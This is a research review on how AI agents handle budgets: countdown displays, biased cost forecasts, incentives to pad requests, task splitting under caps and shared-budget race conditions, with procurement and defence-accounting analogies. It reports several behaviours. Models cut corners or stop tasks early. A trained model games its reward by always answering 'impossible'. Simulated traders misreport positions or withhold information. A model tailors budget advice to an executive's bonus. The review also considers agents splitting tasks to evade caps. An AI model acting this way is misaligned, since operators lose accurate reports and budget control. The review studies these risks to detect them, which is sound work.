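Tool calls are easier for an agent to budget than tokens, because each call uses up one, whereas the agent can't easily tell how many tokens its next step will use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents up to 100 web searches and 100 page visits to answer a difficult question. After every call, a display showed how many of each the agent had used and had left. The display raised accuracy for all three models tested on all three sets of questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

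The agents without a display stopped early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 of its 100 searches on average on one set of questions, because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When the limit was ten of each, the display raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and its cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. This was still cheaper than a limit of 100 without a display, which gave 12.6% accuracy for 9.9 cents.

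However, besides numbers, the display included opening advice on how to search at different levels of remaining budget, and each update urged the agent to make the best use of what it had. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo. In the program-repair experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence produced a gain of 7.2 points, so a gain of one to three points might have nothing to do with the count. But Nabi and colleagues suggest that agents may make better use of limits they can count, and propose repeating their experiment with a quota of actions instead of tokens.

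### Models that react to a countdown

Some of Anthropic's models have reacted too strongly to a countdown. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, automatically receive a message after each tool call showing how many tokens have been used and how many remain.

An engineer at Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work too soon as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit, a habit known as "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, an AI lab, had seen the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that little context space remained, even if it had plenty.

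In the engineer's later tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had largely disappeared, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as gone. Better training may be the reason, or the model may have had no countdown to react to, since Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that receive the automatic messages. Most newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, don't receive them either.

Developers can still give many newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a countdown through task budgets, Anthropic's soft limit. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic warned that if a budget was clearly too small for the job, Claude might refuse the task, do a much smaller version of it or stop partway. It also warned that a bookkeeping mistake by developers can make the countdown fall too fast. Claude then finishes earlier than its true budget requires, so it is responding to the displayed number.

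Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no measurements, but it had little reason to invent the failures. Its descriptions also fit the Sonnet 4.5 reports and conflict with any general claim that models ignore a counter. Training may explain the difference, since a developer can teach a model to follow a countdown, whereas Ramp only added one to the prompt.

### Can an agent game a meter it ignores?

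An agent that behaves the same way whether or not it knows about the cap isn't gaming the cap during that run. The clearest example is GPT-5.4 in Ramp's tests, which never used its tool for requesting more money, though it had an obvious reason to.

This restraint doesn't make the agent honest. The students who padded less than they could have knew they were giving up money, but GPT-5.4 gave no sign of having considered the request. Its restraint may therefore not last if a developer rewards models for noticing their budgets.

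Reacting to a budget isn't necessarily gaming it. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing obvious by stopping early with budget left, and Gemini gained nothing by buying research it didn't need. Both look like poor judgement. Stopping early would become gaming if an agent skipped work to stay under its cap and passed the result off as complete because that earned a better score. An operator who looked only at spending couldn't distinguish this from an agent that finished the work efficiently.

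These experiments all studied models after training, so none of them tested whether training under a hidden cap could teach an agent such a habit.

If models like GPT-5.4 pad their budgets, they will most likely do it when a harness asks them how much they need. The agent never requested more tokens unprompted, but it usually said yes when Ramp's harness asked if it wanted more.

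## Do AI agents pad their cost estimates?

AI agents have mostly underestimated their own costs when researchers asked them for estimates. But the agents in those tests had nothing to gain from a high estimate, so experiments in which an agent could benefit from a false report are better evidence about padding.

### Forecasting the rest of a job

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, in four environments. Three had token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, in which an agent looks up answers to questions; and SWE-bench, a set of software problems. The fourth simulated an electronics distributor, with budgets for money, weeks and warehouse space.

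The method has four steps:

1. An agent does the task without a budget limit while the researchers record each turn and its cost.
2. They show the same model the record up to a certain turn, with a summary of the spending so far.
3. They state a total budget, such as 2,500 tokens for Sokoban. The model either gives a range for the cost still to come or answers "impossible", meaning that the job can't succeed within the budget.
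4. They compare the answer with what the recorded run went on to spend, and repeat this for other turns.

Replaying a finished run keeps the tokens used for estimating separate from the tokens used for the task. An estimated range scores points only if it contains the number of tokens the run went on to use, and narrower ranges score more. If that number is 1,000, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width is also 1,000.

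The models did badly. On runs that succeeded, GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time on SWE-bench, the best result there, and Opus 4.7's did so 30% of the time. The test is demanding because, as Smékal measured, identical reruns differ in cost. But chance variation should produce misses in both directions, and in all twenty combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, and the two Claude models came closest to balanced errors.

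The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

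The results varied greatly between environments. The savings below are the lowest and highest among the five models, and the mistake counts are totals for all five.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |

About half of the answers came from the warehouse runs, as did nearly all of the mistakes and the largest savings. The warehouse is the most artificial case. Its runs had no natural point of success or failure, so the researchers paired each finished run with a cash target and a set of budgets, chosen so that half the runs fell short. The SWE-bench figures are a better guide to coding agents, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs there.

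### Forecasts made before the work starts

The forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected before any coding began were also too low. The instructions included a worked example that ended in a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the models to a low number. To check, the researchers removed the example and retested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably without it, and both underestimated by even more.

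The errors were largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even as actual use rose into the millions. One likely reason is that the harness resends the whole history with every call, which is easy to overlook when planning a job. This can't be the full explanation, because Lin and colleagues excluded repeated text from their counts and still found that the estimates were too low.

Forecasts also cost money. A forecast from GPT-5.2 cost less than 6% of what the task cost. Forecasts from two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, cost more than twice as much as the task and weren't the most accurate.

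### Why low estimates aren't evidence of honesty

Neither study gave the models a reason to pad. In the test by Bai and colleagues, the instructions didn't offer a larger budget or any other benefit for a high forecast. Lin and colleagues asked for ranges as tight as possible, so padding would have violated the instructions. Their format also discouraged high answers, because a model that expected to exceed the remaining budget had to answer "impossible" instead of giving a larger figure. This rule may have caused some of the low bias.

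A request can be too low and still contain slack, because slack depends on what the requester privately expects. Suppose a job will cost $1.00, but the agent expects it to cost $0.50 and would honestly request $0.60 to allow for uncertainty. If it asks for $0.80 instead, it has padded its request by $0.20 and will still run out of money. An operator who compared the request with the true cost would see only an underestimate.

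Better forecasting would remove this confusion, and training can improve it. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate costs in Sokoban. At first, its estimated ranges contained the true cost in 10.5% of the cases where success was possible. Training on correct answers, followed by reinforcement learning, raised that figure to 47%.

After training with reinforcement learning alone, the model answered "impossible" every time. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points and a good range could earn up to 1.8, a weighting meant to discourage this habit. But half of the test cases really were impossible, so the habit earned an average of 0.1, up from 0.02 before training, while making the model's reports useless. The model's cost reports had changed to suit the reward, although it wasn't padding them.

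### Exaggerating by a known amount

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave models a reason to exaggerate. They used a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. A sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The receiver wants *a* to equal ω, but the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal:

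receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

In budgeting terms, ω could be the cost of a job, and the sender would like funding of *b* more than that.

Eight models played the sender, with biases (*b*) between 0 and 0.12. They usually sent just a number, typically ω + *b*. With no bias, they reported ω exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of ω + 0.01. The same pattern held at larger biases, although the messages became somewhat less informative. Instructions to maximise their own payoff produced almost the same results as instructions that stressed accurate and honest communication.

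Whether this exaggeration works depends on whether the receiver trusts the report. Suppose ω is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, so the sender reports 0.62. A trusting receiver chooses 0.62, which is what the sender wanted. But a receiver who has seen earlier reports alongside the true values can work out that they are always 0.12 too high. That receiver subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.50. The sender then loses 0.12², or 0.0144, the same as if the receiver had known the truth.

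An operator who records what each task really costs could correct an agent's requests in the same way, as long as the padding is consistent. Padding that changes from task to task is harder to remove. Marking down every request also leaves an honest agent short of money.

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a sender in this position will be vague. With a bias of 0.12, a self-interested sender can credibly reveal no more than whether ω lies above or below 0.26. The models didn't adopt this strategy unprompted, but some could work it out or recall it when told how many intervals the theory allows. Given that number, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

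Being vague wouldn't have helped the sender here, though. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical receiver that had learned to correct for the bias. With that receiver, the sender's average loss is 0.0496 for the vague message and 0.0144 for a report that reveals ω. They acknowledge that their results can't show what the models would do when vagueness helps the sender.

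The game differs from a budget request in two other ways. The sender's ideal exaggeration is fixed, so if the receiver is trusting, adding more than *b* hurts the sender, whereas a manager who keeps the surplus usually wants as much as headquarters will approve. The instructions also asked for "one short message", not a statement of ω, so a model that sent 0.62 may have been recommending an action without making any false claim. People often padded less when they had to state a cost as a fact.

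### False reports in a simulated trading firm

In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which Llama-3.3-70B played every role. Two traders took positions and reported them to a manager, who couldn't see the actual positions. The simulator recorded them, so the researchers could identify false reports without judging the traders' intentions.

The experiment used two versions of the firm. In the first, a fixed rule adjusted the traders' budgets according to their true actions, so lying gained them nothing. In the second, the manager divided a pot of capital between the traders based only on their reports. Traders made 1,200 decisions in each version. They misreported their positions 23 times in the first version and 4 times in the second, where a false report might have helped them.

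If the traders had been lying for gain, the difference should have gone the other way. This is weak evidence against the idea that a model will lie whenever a report affects its budget. Almost half of the 23 false reports came from one of the five levels of pressure that the firm's founder applied, and none came from the highest, so many of them may have been errors.

It's also unclear whether lying benefited the traders in the second version. Only three of the four false reports came before a division of capital, and the traders who made them lost a little capital on average. The traders also may not have realized they could gain by lying, because their standing instructions told them that their profit, budget and rank counted but didn't explain that the manager would use their reports to divide the capital.

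The traders kept quiet more often than they lied. Each round, a trader received a hint about the market and could share it with the other trader. In the first version, traders withheld 63 hints that would have helped the firm, and in the second they withheld 47. An agent could similarly get a larger budget by not mentioning a cheaper way to do the job, and an operator who checked only for false statements wouldn't notice.

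### Bending a budget for someone else

An agent has no bonus of its own, but the person it reports to might. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) contains an example in which the model ERNIE 4.5 advised a chief executive on whether to spend $80,000 on marketing. The executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if quarterly profit reached a target. The model recommended spending nothing, and its reasoning gave priority to the bonus. (It also subtracted the $80,000 from profit if the company spent it and added $80,000 if it didn't, which counts the same money twice.)

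The researchers chose this example for its language about bonuses and targets, so it can't show how common such advice is. The model also cut a budget instead of padding one. But an agent that adjusts its recommendations to suit its boss could also inflate a request if the boss benefits from a large budget. The students who shared their slack with an assistant padded more than those who kept it all, and an agent might similarly use its boss's interests to justify padding.

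### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to give a model private knowledge of a cost, ask it to request a budget and let it keep the surplus. Some studies come close. In *Talking terms*, AI agents negotiate supply contracts, and in some cases only the supplier knows its own costs. But a supplier that quotes a price above its cost is bargaining rather than claiming that its costs are that high.

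In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents request computing power from a shared server, and requests that make sense individually can overload it together. An agent in this setup can request too much without misstating what its work costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) deals with hidden effort rather than hidden costs. It examines whether agents put in costly effort when a teammate gets most of the benefit.

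The budgeting game that accountants use with students could fill the gap. The main difficulty is finding something for the agent to keep, since it can't spend money on itself. Leftover tokens could work if the agent had a second task to use them on. For example:

1. The experimenter tells the agent that its first task will cost exactly 40,000 tokens, and that the operator doesn't know this.
2. The harness asks the agent how much it needs and approves any request up to 100,000 tokens.
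3. For half of the agents, unused tokens carry over to a second task that has no budget of its own. For the other half, they disappear.
4. The experimenter compares the average request in the two groups.

The harness has to prompt the agent for a budget request, because GPT-5.4 never used the request tool that Ramp Labs gave it. Telling the agent exactly how many tokens the task requires means that it needs no safety margin and that forecasting errors can't hide padding. If requests averaged 42,000 tokens when unused tokens expired and 65,000 when they carried over, the extra 23,000 would be a response to being able to keep them.

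The comparison group is essential because a model may misstate a number even when it has nothing to gain. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models bid under rules designed to make honesty the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Because models can differ this much, a padding test on one model would also reveal little about others.

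The experimenter could then add some of the restraints that worked on people. They could require some agents to state the task's cost as a fact and let others ask for an amount. The harness could also refuse some requests, or warn the agent that someone would later compare its request with the true cost.

Padding is harder to detect on real tasks because nobody knows their exact cost in advance. But an experimenter can run many copies of the same AI model, which isn't possible with human managers. Some copies could forecast a job's cost with nothing at stake, while others request a budget for the same job and keep what they don't spend. The forecasts would give a reasonable idea of what the requesting copies privately expected. This would work only if the forecasting copies didn't suspect that their answers would affect a later budget. If they did, they would have a reason to pad too.

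## Do caps lead people to split purchases, and agents to split tasks?

An agent with no say in its budget can't pad it, but it may still be able to split its task so that each part falls under the limit. The best evidence on whether people split purchases this way comes from public purchasing, because many governments keep records of what officials buy and let them skip some formalities below a fixed value.

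### Counting purchases just below a limit

Economists rarely catch an official splitting an order, so they look at the values of many purchases together. Without a limit, the number of purchases should fall fairly smoothly as their value rises. If officials are avoiding a limit, there will be more purchases just below it and fewer just above it than that smooth decline predicts, a pattern economists call bunching.

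Suppose an agency must hold an open tender for anything above $10,000. Well away from that limit, each $1,000 band contains ten fewer purchases than the band below it. Continuing this trend through the limit gives the expected numbers:

| Value of purchase | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000–9,000 | 110 | 110 |
| $9,000–10,000 | 100 | 160 |
| $10,000–11,000 | 90 | 40 |
| $11,000–12,000 | 80 | 70 |
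| $12,000–13,000 | 70 | 70 |

The band just below the limit has 60 more purchases than expected, and the two bands above it have 60 fewer. Dividing the excess by the expected 100 gives an "excess mass" of 0.6.

Splitting would produce this spike, but so would other behaviour, such as trimming purchases to fit under the limit. If officials trimmed 60 purchases, the total number would stay the same. If they split each of the 60, for example turning an $11,000 order into orders of $9,900 and $1,100, there would be 60 additional small orders further below the limit. If they abandoned some purchases altogether, the gap above the limit would be bigger than the spike below it. The method can also miss splitting, because an $11,000 order cut in half becomes two orders of $5,500, both well below the limit.

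### Czech building contracts

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. The reform let officials invite bids from at least five firms they chose, instead of opening the bidding to everyone, if they expected the contract to be worth less than a set limit. For construction, the limit was 20 million Czech crowns (CZK), or about $1 million.

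Palguta (2016), which includes a version of the same study, estimates that 581 more construction contracts than expected fell within CZK 750,000 below the limit. This excess is 9.35 times the number a smooth curve predicts for an average band of CZK 250,000. The ratio was 3.0 for services and 2.0 for goods, whose prices are easier to check.

Some of that spike would have existed anyway, because Czech officials already favoured round millions before the reform. Palguta and Pertold therefore prefer to compare the years before and after it, and they find that the number of contracts in the band just below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The construction spike also stayed at CZK 20 million as building prices rose, which suggests officials were responding to the rule.

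None of this shows that officials divided projects. The study counts whole projects by the value officials expected before bids came in, and firms could bid above that estimate. An official could get a CZK 21 million project under the limit by estimating it at 19.9 million. The incentive here is to estimate too low, the reverse of padding.

### Did American officials split their contracts?

*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) tested directly for splitting, using US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below a threshold, contracting officers could buy using informal quotations, without most of the usual paperwork and oversight. When the threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, the spike in contracts just below it moved too. Food contracts showed almost no spike, probably because many counted as ordinary commercial goods, which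 qualified for simplified buying up to $7 million.

Under the old threshold, an officer could have split a $120,000 contract into one of $100,000 and one of $20,000. Federal rules forbid this, and auditors investigate suspected cases. Carril looked for splitting in the data in two ways.

In the first test, Carril kept only cases in which an office had bought from a given firm just once that year. If officers were dividing contracts with the same supplier, the spike should have shrunk, but it hardly changed. It also didn't change when Carril kept only cases in which an office had bought a given product once.

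The second test used the rise in the threshold. After the rise, offices that had bunched heavily signed more contracts than before, relative to other offices. If they had been splitting purchases, they should have signed fewer, because the higher limit would have made some of that splitting unnecessary.

Carril concludes that splitting was unlikely to be pervasive. Both versions of the first test could still have missed some splitting, for instance if an officer bought parts of a job from different firms under different product codes. The data also exclude purchases of $5,000 or less, so if an officer split a contract slightly over the limit, the smaller piece could be missing.

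Under the lower threshold, officers seem mostly to have bought less or nothing at all. Carril estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and over $500 million in extra annual spending. An agent under a cap can likewise do less of the job, even if there is no loophole in how its spending is counted.

### Was avoiding the rules wasteful?

Once contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 qualified for the lighter rules, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800, or 32%, and their delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. The comparison is imperfect because the new threshold also changed which contracts fell in that range, but the results held when Carril compared contracts for the same narrowly defined product from the same office. Carril's model suggests that officers acting in the government's interest handled about 82% of transactions, and that the best threshold for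 the government would be $345,000.

*Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, similarly found that Italian administrations manipulated the values of public works contracts to stay under regulatory thresholds, and that this reduced the works' duration, delays and cost overruns.

The Czech results are less reassuring. Palguta and Pertold found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Just below the limit, these firms also charged more, relative to the official estimate, than firms with traceable owners. The data don't cover the quality of the work, so they can't show whether the extra flexibility also had benefits. Still, the contrast suggests that the harm from getting around a limit depends on how officials want to use their freedom, and that a spike alone is poor evidence of waste.

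### How fresh allowances multiply a cap

An agent can split a job with a single tool call that starts a sub-agent. Whether this gives the agent more money to spend depends on how the harness counts the sub-agent's spending.

Suppose the cap is $0.50 for each agent. The main agent starts five sub-agents, and each gets its own $0.50. The job can now cost

6 × $0.50 = $3.00.

If each of the five agents starts five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents, and the job can cost $15.50 without any agent exceeding its cap.

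Docker gives this multiplication as the reason its agents share one spending count when they use the same named budget. Other software keeps the counts separate. In *Recipe — Research with sub-agents*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework Warlock.js, two sub-agents each have their own counter, which starts at zero. The developer sets a limit for each delegated task, so the limit on the whole job depends on how many tasks the main agent delegates.

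Starting new sessions can have the same effect. Docker's budget covers one session, however many messages the user sends, and each new session gets a new budget. A job spread over four sessions can cost $2 under a $0.50 cap. Restarting the server also resets the counters, even if the agent then resumes an old conversation. Docker says openly that the budget is a ceiling for each session, but an operator who thinks it limits the whole job will be surprised by the bill.

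A harness can avoid the multiplication by taking each sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's, but this only works if the bookkeeping is right. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that divides budgets this way. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus $1 would have raised the parent's allowance by $1. The next version fixed the bug.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending. The largest loss was about $2,150 in unintended spending, reported by a single user.

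Khan started with public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Each project needed at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) and either some kind of budget setting or a fault report with a cost overrun in its title. Khan searched the reports of 21 such projects for words like "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates that reported a loss or a surge in tokens, described how the failure happened, or showed the project's maintainers acknowledging the problem.

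Only 63 of the 110 entries were confirmed overruns that users had experienced. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. The rest were 14 requests for new features and 5 borderline cases. A second person independently labelled the entries and agreed with the original labels 89% of the time. However, those labels mainly separated fixed bugs, unfixed bugs and feature requests, which don't correspond closely to the categories used to count the 63. That count therefore depends more on Khan's own judgement than the high agreement might suggest.

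The catalogue shows that overruns happen in many independently developed projects. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody files a fault report about a run that stayed within budget. Khan also chose projects partly because they had budget trouble, and the catalogue excludes closed products and incidents that companies kept private. In a separate check of 20 popular projects chosen without any cost-related keywords, 12 had at least one report that seemed to qualify, but this is a share of projects rather than of runs. Entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but many more people were using agents, so the rise doesn't mean that agents became worse at staying within budget.

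### The delegation race

Sharing one balance doesn't prevent overspending if several sub-agents check it at the same moment. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 10. Two agents each see that nothing has been spent, and each spends 6. Both checks were correct when the agents made them, but the total is 12.

Khan assigns 11 of the 110 entries to a group of failures in which this kind of race occurs during delegation. That figure is approximate, because the 110 include entries that aren't confirmed overruns and a second person who sorted the entries into the same eight groups agreed with Khan only moderately.

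To reproduce the race, Khan wrote a small program in which three sub-agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Before calling the model, each sub-agent checked whether the balance could cover an estimated cost of 31 units. It recorded the actual cost, 23 units, only after the reply arrived. While the first sub-agent waited for its reply, the other two checked the balance, which was still 60 units, and made their own calls. The three calls cost 69 units in total, 9 more than the cap.

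Khan compared this program with versions that reserved the money first or divided it in advance:

| How the sub-agents got their money | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, cost recorded afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, estimate reserved first | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
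| Separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30-to-0 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers every time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. They show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The faulty program also stayed within its cap whenever the cap was large enough for all three sub-agents, so a developer could test it many times without noticing the fault.

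An overshoot of nine units is small, but it grows with the number of sub-agents. Ten sub-agents making the same check at the same time would spend 230 units, almost four times the cap.

The safe versions also had drawbacks. With reservations, only one sub-agent ran, because two estimates of 31 don't fit into 60. If the others had waited instead of giving up, a second could have run, since the first left 60 − 23 = 37 units, enough for another reservation of 31. With separate shares of 20, no sub-agent had enough to start, so the whole budget went unused.

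Lost or late messages can also break a shared budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists lost replies, repeated messages and work that finishes after the harness has stopped waiting for it. Suppose a harness gives up on a slow sub-agent, returns its reservation to the balance and starts a replacement. If the first sub-agent then finishes, the operator pays for both.

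### Has any agent split a task because of its cap?

All of these overruns can happen without the agent wanting more money or even knowing it has a budget. Like the duplicated counter that Microsoft's engineers found, they come from how the software counts. An agent that split tasks by choice would start extra sub-agents or sessions to get their new allowances.

No published experiment or documented case seems to show an agent splitting a task to stay under a cap. Khan traces the delegation race to code that checks a balance before earlier spending is deducted, which requires no decision by the agent. But the catalogue is not strong evidence that agents never split tasks by choice, because a fault report usually describes a bill and a bug, and its writer may not know why the agent delegated the work.

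*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detectors on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". The sentence was a test sample, not a plan found in an agent's reasoning. A scanner for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules gave it a score of 0, while a language model judge gave it 0.95. An agent that split payments without stating its reason would be harder to catch. On test cases where the action contradicted the stated reasoning, the same judge scored only 0.05, because it was given the reasoning but not the action.

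Agents also have good reasons to delegate, since sub-agents can work in parallel and each starts without the long history that makes later calls expensive. Using many sub-agents is therefore no more suspicious in itself than making many small purchases. Current models may not try to get extra allowances anyway, since GPT-5.4 didn't even ask for more budget in Ramp's tests.

The economists' method would be little help in detecting when agents split tasks deliberately. Officials can sign contracts above a threshold, so a spike below it reflects a choice. But a hard cap stops every expensive run at about the same cost, so costs will pile up there whether or not agents are splitting tasks.

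A better test would give agents the same large job under the same tight cap and vary only how sub-agents are funded. In one half of the agents, sub-agents would draw on the main agent's balance, while in the other half each sub-agent would bring a fresh allowance. The instructions would state the rule for each group. If the second group delegated more, and the difference grew as the experimenter tightened the cap, the agents would be splitting the job at least partly to get around the cap.

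## Do people and agents move costs to accounts that are not capped?

Cost shifting changes which account pays for a job, whereas splitting changes the job's size on paper. Economists have long suspected American defence companies of cost shifting, because the government reimburses the costs of some of their work, while they sell the rest at a fixed price. AI agents have similar opportunities, because an operator may cap only one of the accounts that a task draws on.

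### How shared overhead moves costs

Some of a factory's costs, such as its managers' salaries, don't belong to any one contract. Companies collect them in an overhead pool and divide the pool among their contracts. Rogerson (1992), in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, explains that defence firms usually divided the pool in proportion to direct labour, the wages of the people working on each contract. A firm that uses more labour on a contract therefore charges more overhead to that contract too.

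Suppose a firm has two contracts and $300 in shared overhead. The first customer reimburses the job's recorded cost, and the second pays a fixed $300. Each job needs $100 of labour. The firm then adds $100 of unnecessary labour to the first job.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on reimbursed job | $100 | $200 |
| Labour on fixed-price job | $100 | $100 |
| Overhead charged to reimbursed job | $150 | $200 |
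| Overhead charged to fixed-price job | $150 | $100 |
| First customer pays | $250 | $400 |
| Second customer pays | $300 | $300 |
| Firm's total spending | $500 | $600 |
| Firm's profit | $50 | $100 |

The firm wastes $100 and receives $150 more. The reimbursed job now has two-thirds of the labour, so it carries two-thirds of the overhead, and its customer pays $50 that the other job used to bear. (The costs come from an example of Rogerson's, in which the fixed-price work is a commercial product.)

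More generally, let L₁ be the labour on the reimbursed job, L₂ the labour on the fixed-price job, and H the overhead. The first customer pays

L₁ + H × L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

and one more dollar of labour on the first job brings in

1 + H × L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)².

In the example, the first wasted dollar brings in $1.75. The return falls as the waste grows, so the full $100 brings in $150 rather than $175. If the firm has no fixed-price work, L₂ is zero and a wasted dollar brings in $1, so the firm gains nothing. Rogerson estimated from the cost data of four large aerospace contractors that an extra dollar of labour on a well-funded contract with a single supplier would bring in between $1.20 and $1.44.

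A firm can also get this benefit without obvious waste. If it uses $100 of labour to make a part for the reimbursed job instead of buying the part for $100, its total spending stays the same, but $50 of overhead still moves to that job. Rogerson therefore predicts that firms will automate too little and make too much in-house on work whose price follows its cost, and do the opposite on their other work.

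Shifting overhead is harder to catch than padding an estimate. An auditor can detect padding by comparing the estimate with what the firm later spent. But a firm that shifts overhead really does spend the money, so the same comparison would not reveal the shift. Rogerson argues that audits are fairly good at showing whether a firm spent what it said it would, but fairly poor at showing whether it needed to.

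### Did defence firms take the opportunity?

Rogerson showed that firms had an incentive to shift costs, but not that they did so. Two other studies from 1992 looked for signs of cost shifting in company data. *Economic Moat* (Fernando, 2021), a US Air Force thesis that reviews this research, reports that Lichtenberg found higher returns on assets at companies that did more of their business with the government. Defence contractors earned 68% to 82% more than companies with no government contracts, and Lichtenberg suggested cost shifting as a reason.

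Thomas and Tung found that contractors tended to put more than necessary into the pension plans of employees who worked on defence contracts, where the government reimbursed the contributions. Companies that worked only for the government had less incentive to do this, which is consistent with the formula above. The pension study seems the more direct evidence, because it examines a cost that companies could move instead of inferring the movement from profits.

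Profits are hard to use as evidence of cost shifting. In the worked example, the reimbursed job makes no profit before or after the shift, because its customer pays exactly the recorded cost. The extra $50 appears as profit on the fixed-price job. High profits on government work could therefore have a cause other than cost shifting.

McGowan and Vendrzyk (2002), in *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry*, tested whether cost shifting explained the high profits by comparing segments, the parts of a business that companies report on separately. Mixed segments did both government and commercial work, so their managers had the most room to move costs between customers. If cost shifting were the explanation, these segments should have been especially profitable. But from 1984 to 1989, when competition for defence contracts was weak, purely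 government segments were more profitable than mixed or commercial ones. The 100 largest contractors, which probably had more market power, did no better than the rest. From 1994 to 1998, when competition was stronger, Fernando reports no significant difference between the three kinds of segment.

This is good evidence that cost shifting wasn't the main source of the 1980s profits, and weak competition seems a better explanation. It is weaker evidence that firms didn't shift costs at all, since a modest amount could easily go undetected in figures for a whole segment.

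A firm may be able to shift costs to a reimbursed job just by changing how it divides overhead. Suppose its reimbursed job uses $200 of labour and $100 of materials, and its fixed-price job uses the reverse. The reimbursed job bears $200 of a $300 overhead pool if the firm divides the pool in proportion to labour cost, but $150 if it uses total cost. *An examination of the economic consequences associated with government contractors' choice* (McGowan and Vendrzyk, 1999) showed that this choice could raise a firm's profit, but its survey of leading federal contractors didn't suggest that firms exploited it. Firms tended to divide overhead by total cost, even where a single item such as labour might have suited their costs better. These answers are probably more reliable than managers' answers about their own budgetary slack, because an outsider can check which rule a firm uses.

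There is newer evidence on the other side. Fernando, Chen and Gunny (2014) studied American companies with federal contracts between 2005 and 2010. Companies reported higher profits and more spending on research and administration in years when they had cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses costs and adds a margin. The link with profit was weaker where the government applied its cost accounting standards. This pattern is consistent with firms moving costs to the government, but cost-plus contracts often cover immature technology, which would require more research anyway.

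### When Medicare fixed one of its payments

A reform of American hospital funding came closer to capping one account and leaving another open. Until 1983, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, reimbursed hospitals for the costs they reported. It then began to pay fixed amounts for inpatients, but payments for outpatients still depended on costs. A hospital could gain by classifying a treatment as outpatient care, or by assigning more of its shared costs to the outpatient department.

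Eldenberg and Kallapur (1996), as summarised by Fernando, found that hospitals' revenue from Medicare outpatients then grew rapidly compared with their revenue from other patients. Hospitals also allocated more of their costs to outpatient care. A general trend in medicine is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected other patients too. But some of the change may have been real, since a fixed payment also rewards hospitals for treating people without admitting them, and a department that treats more patients should bear more overhead.

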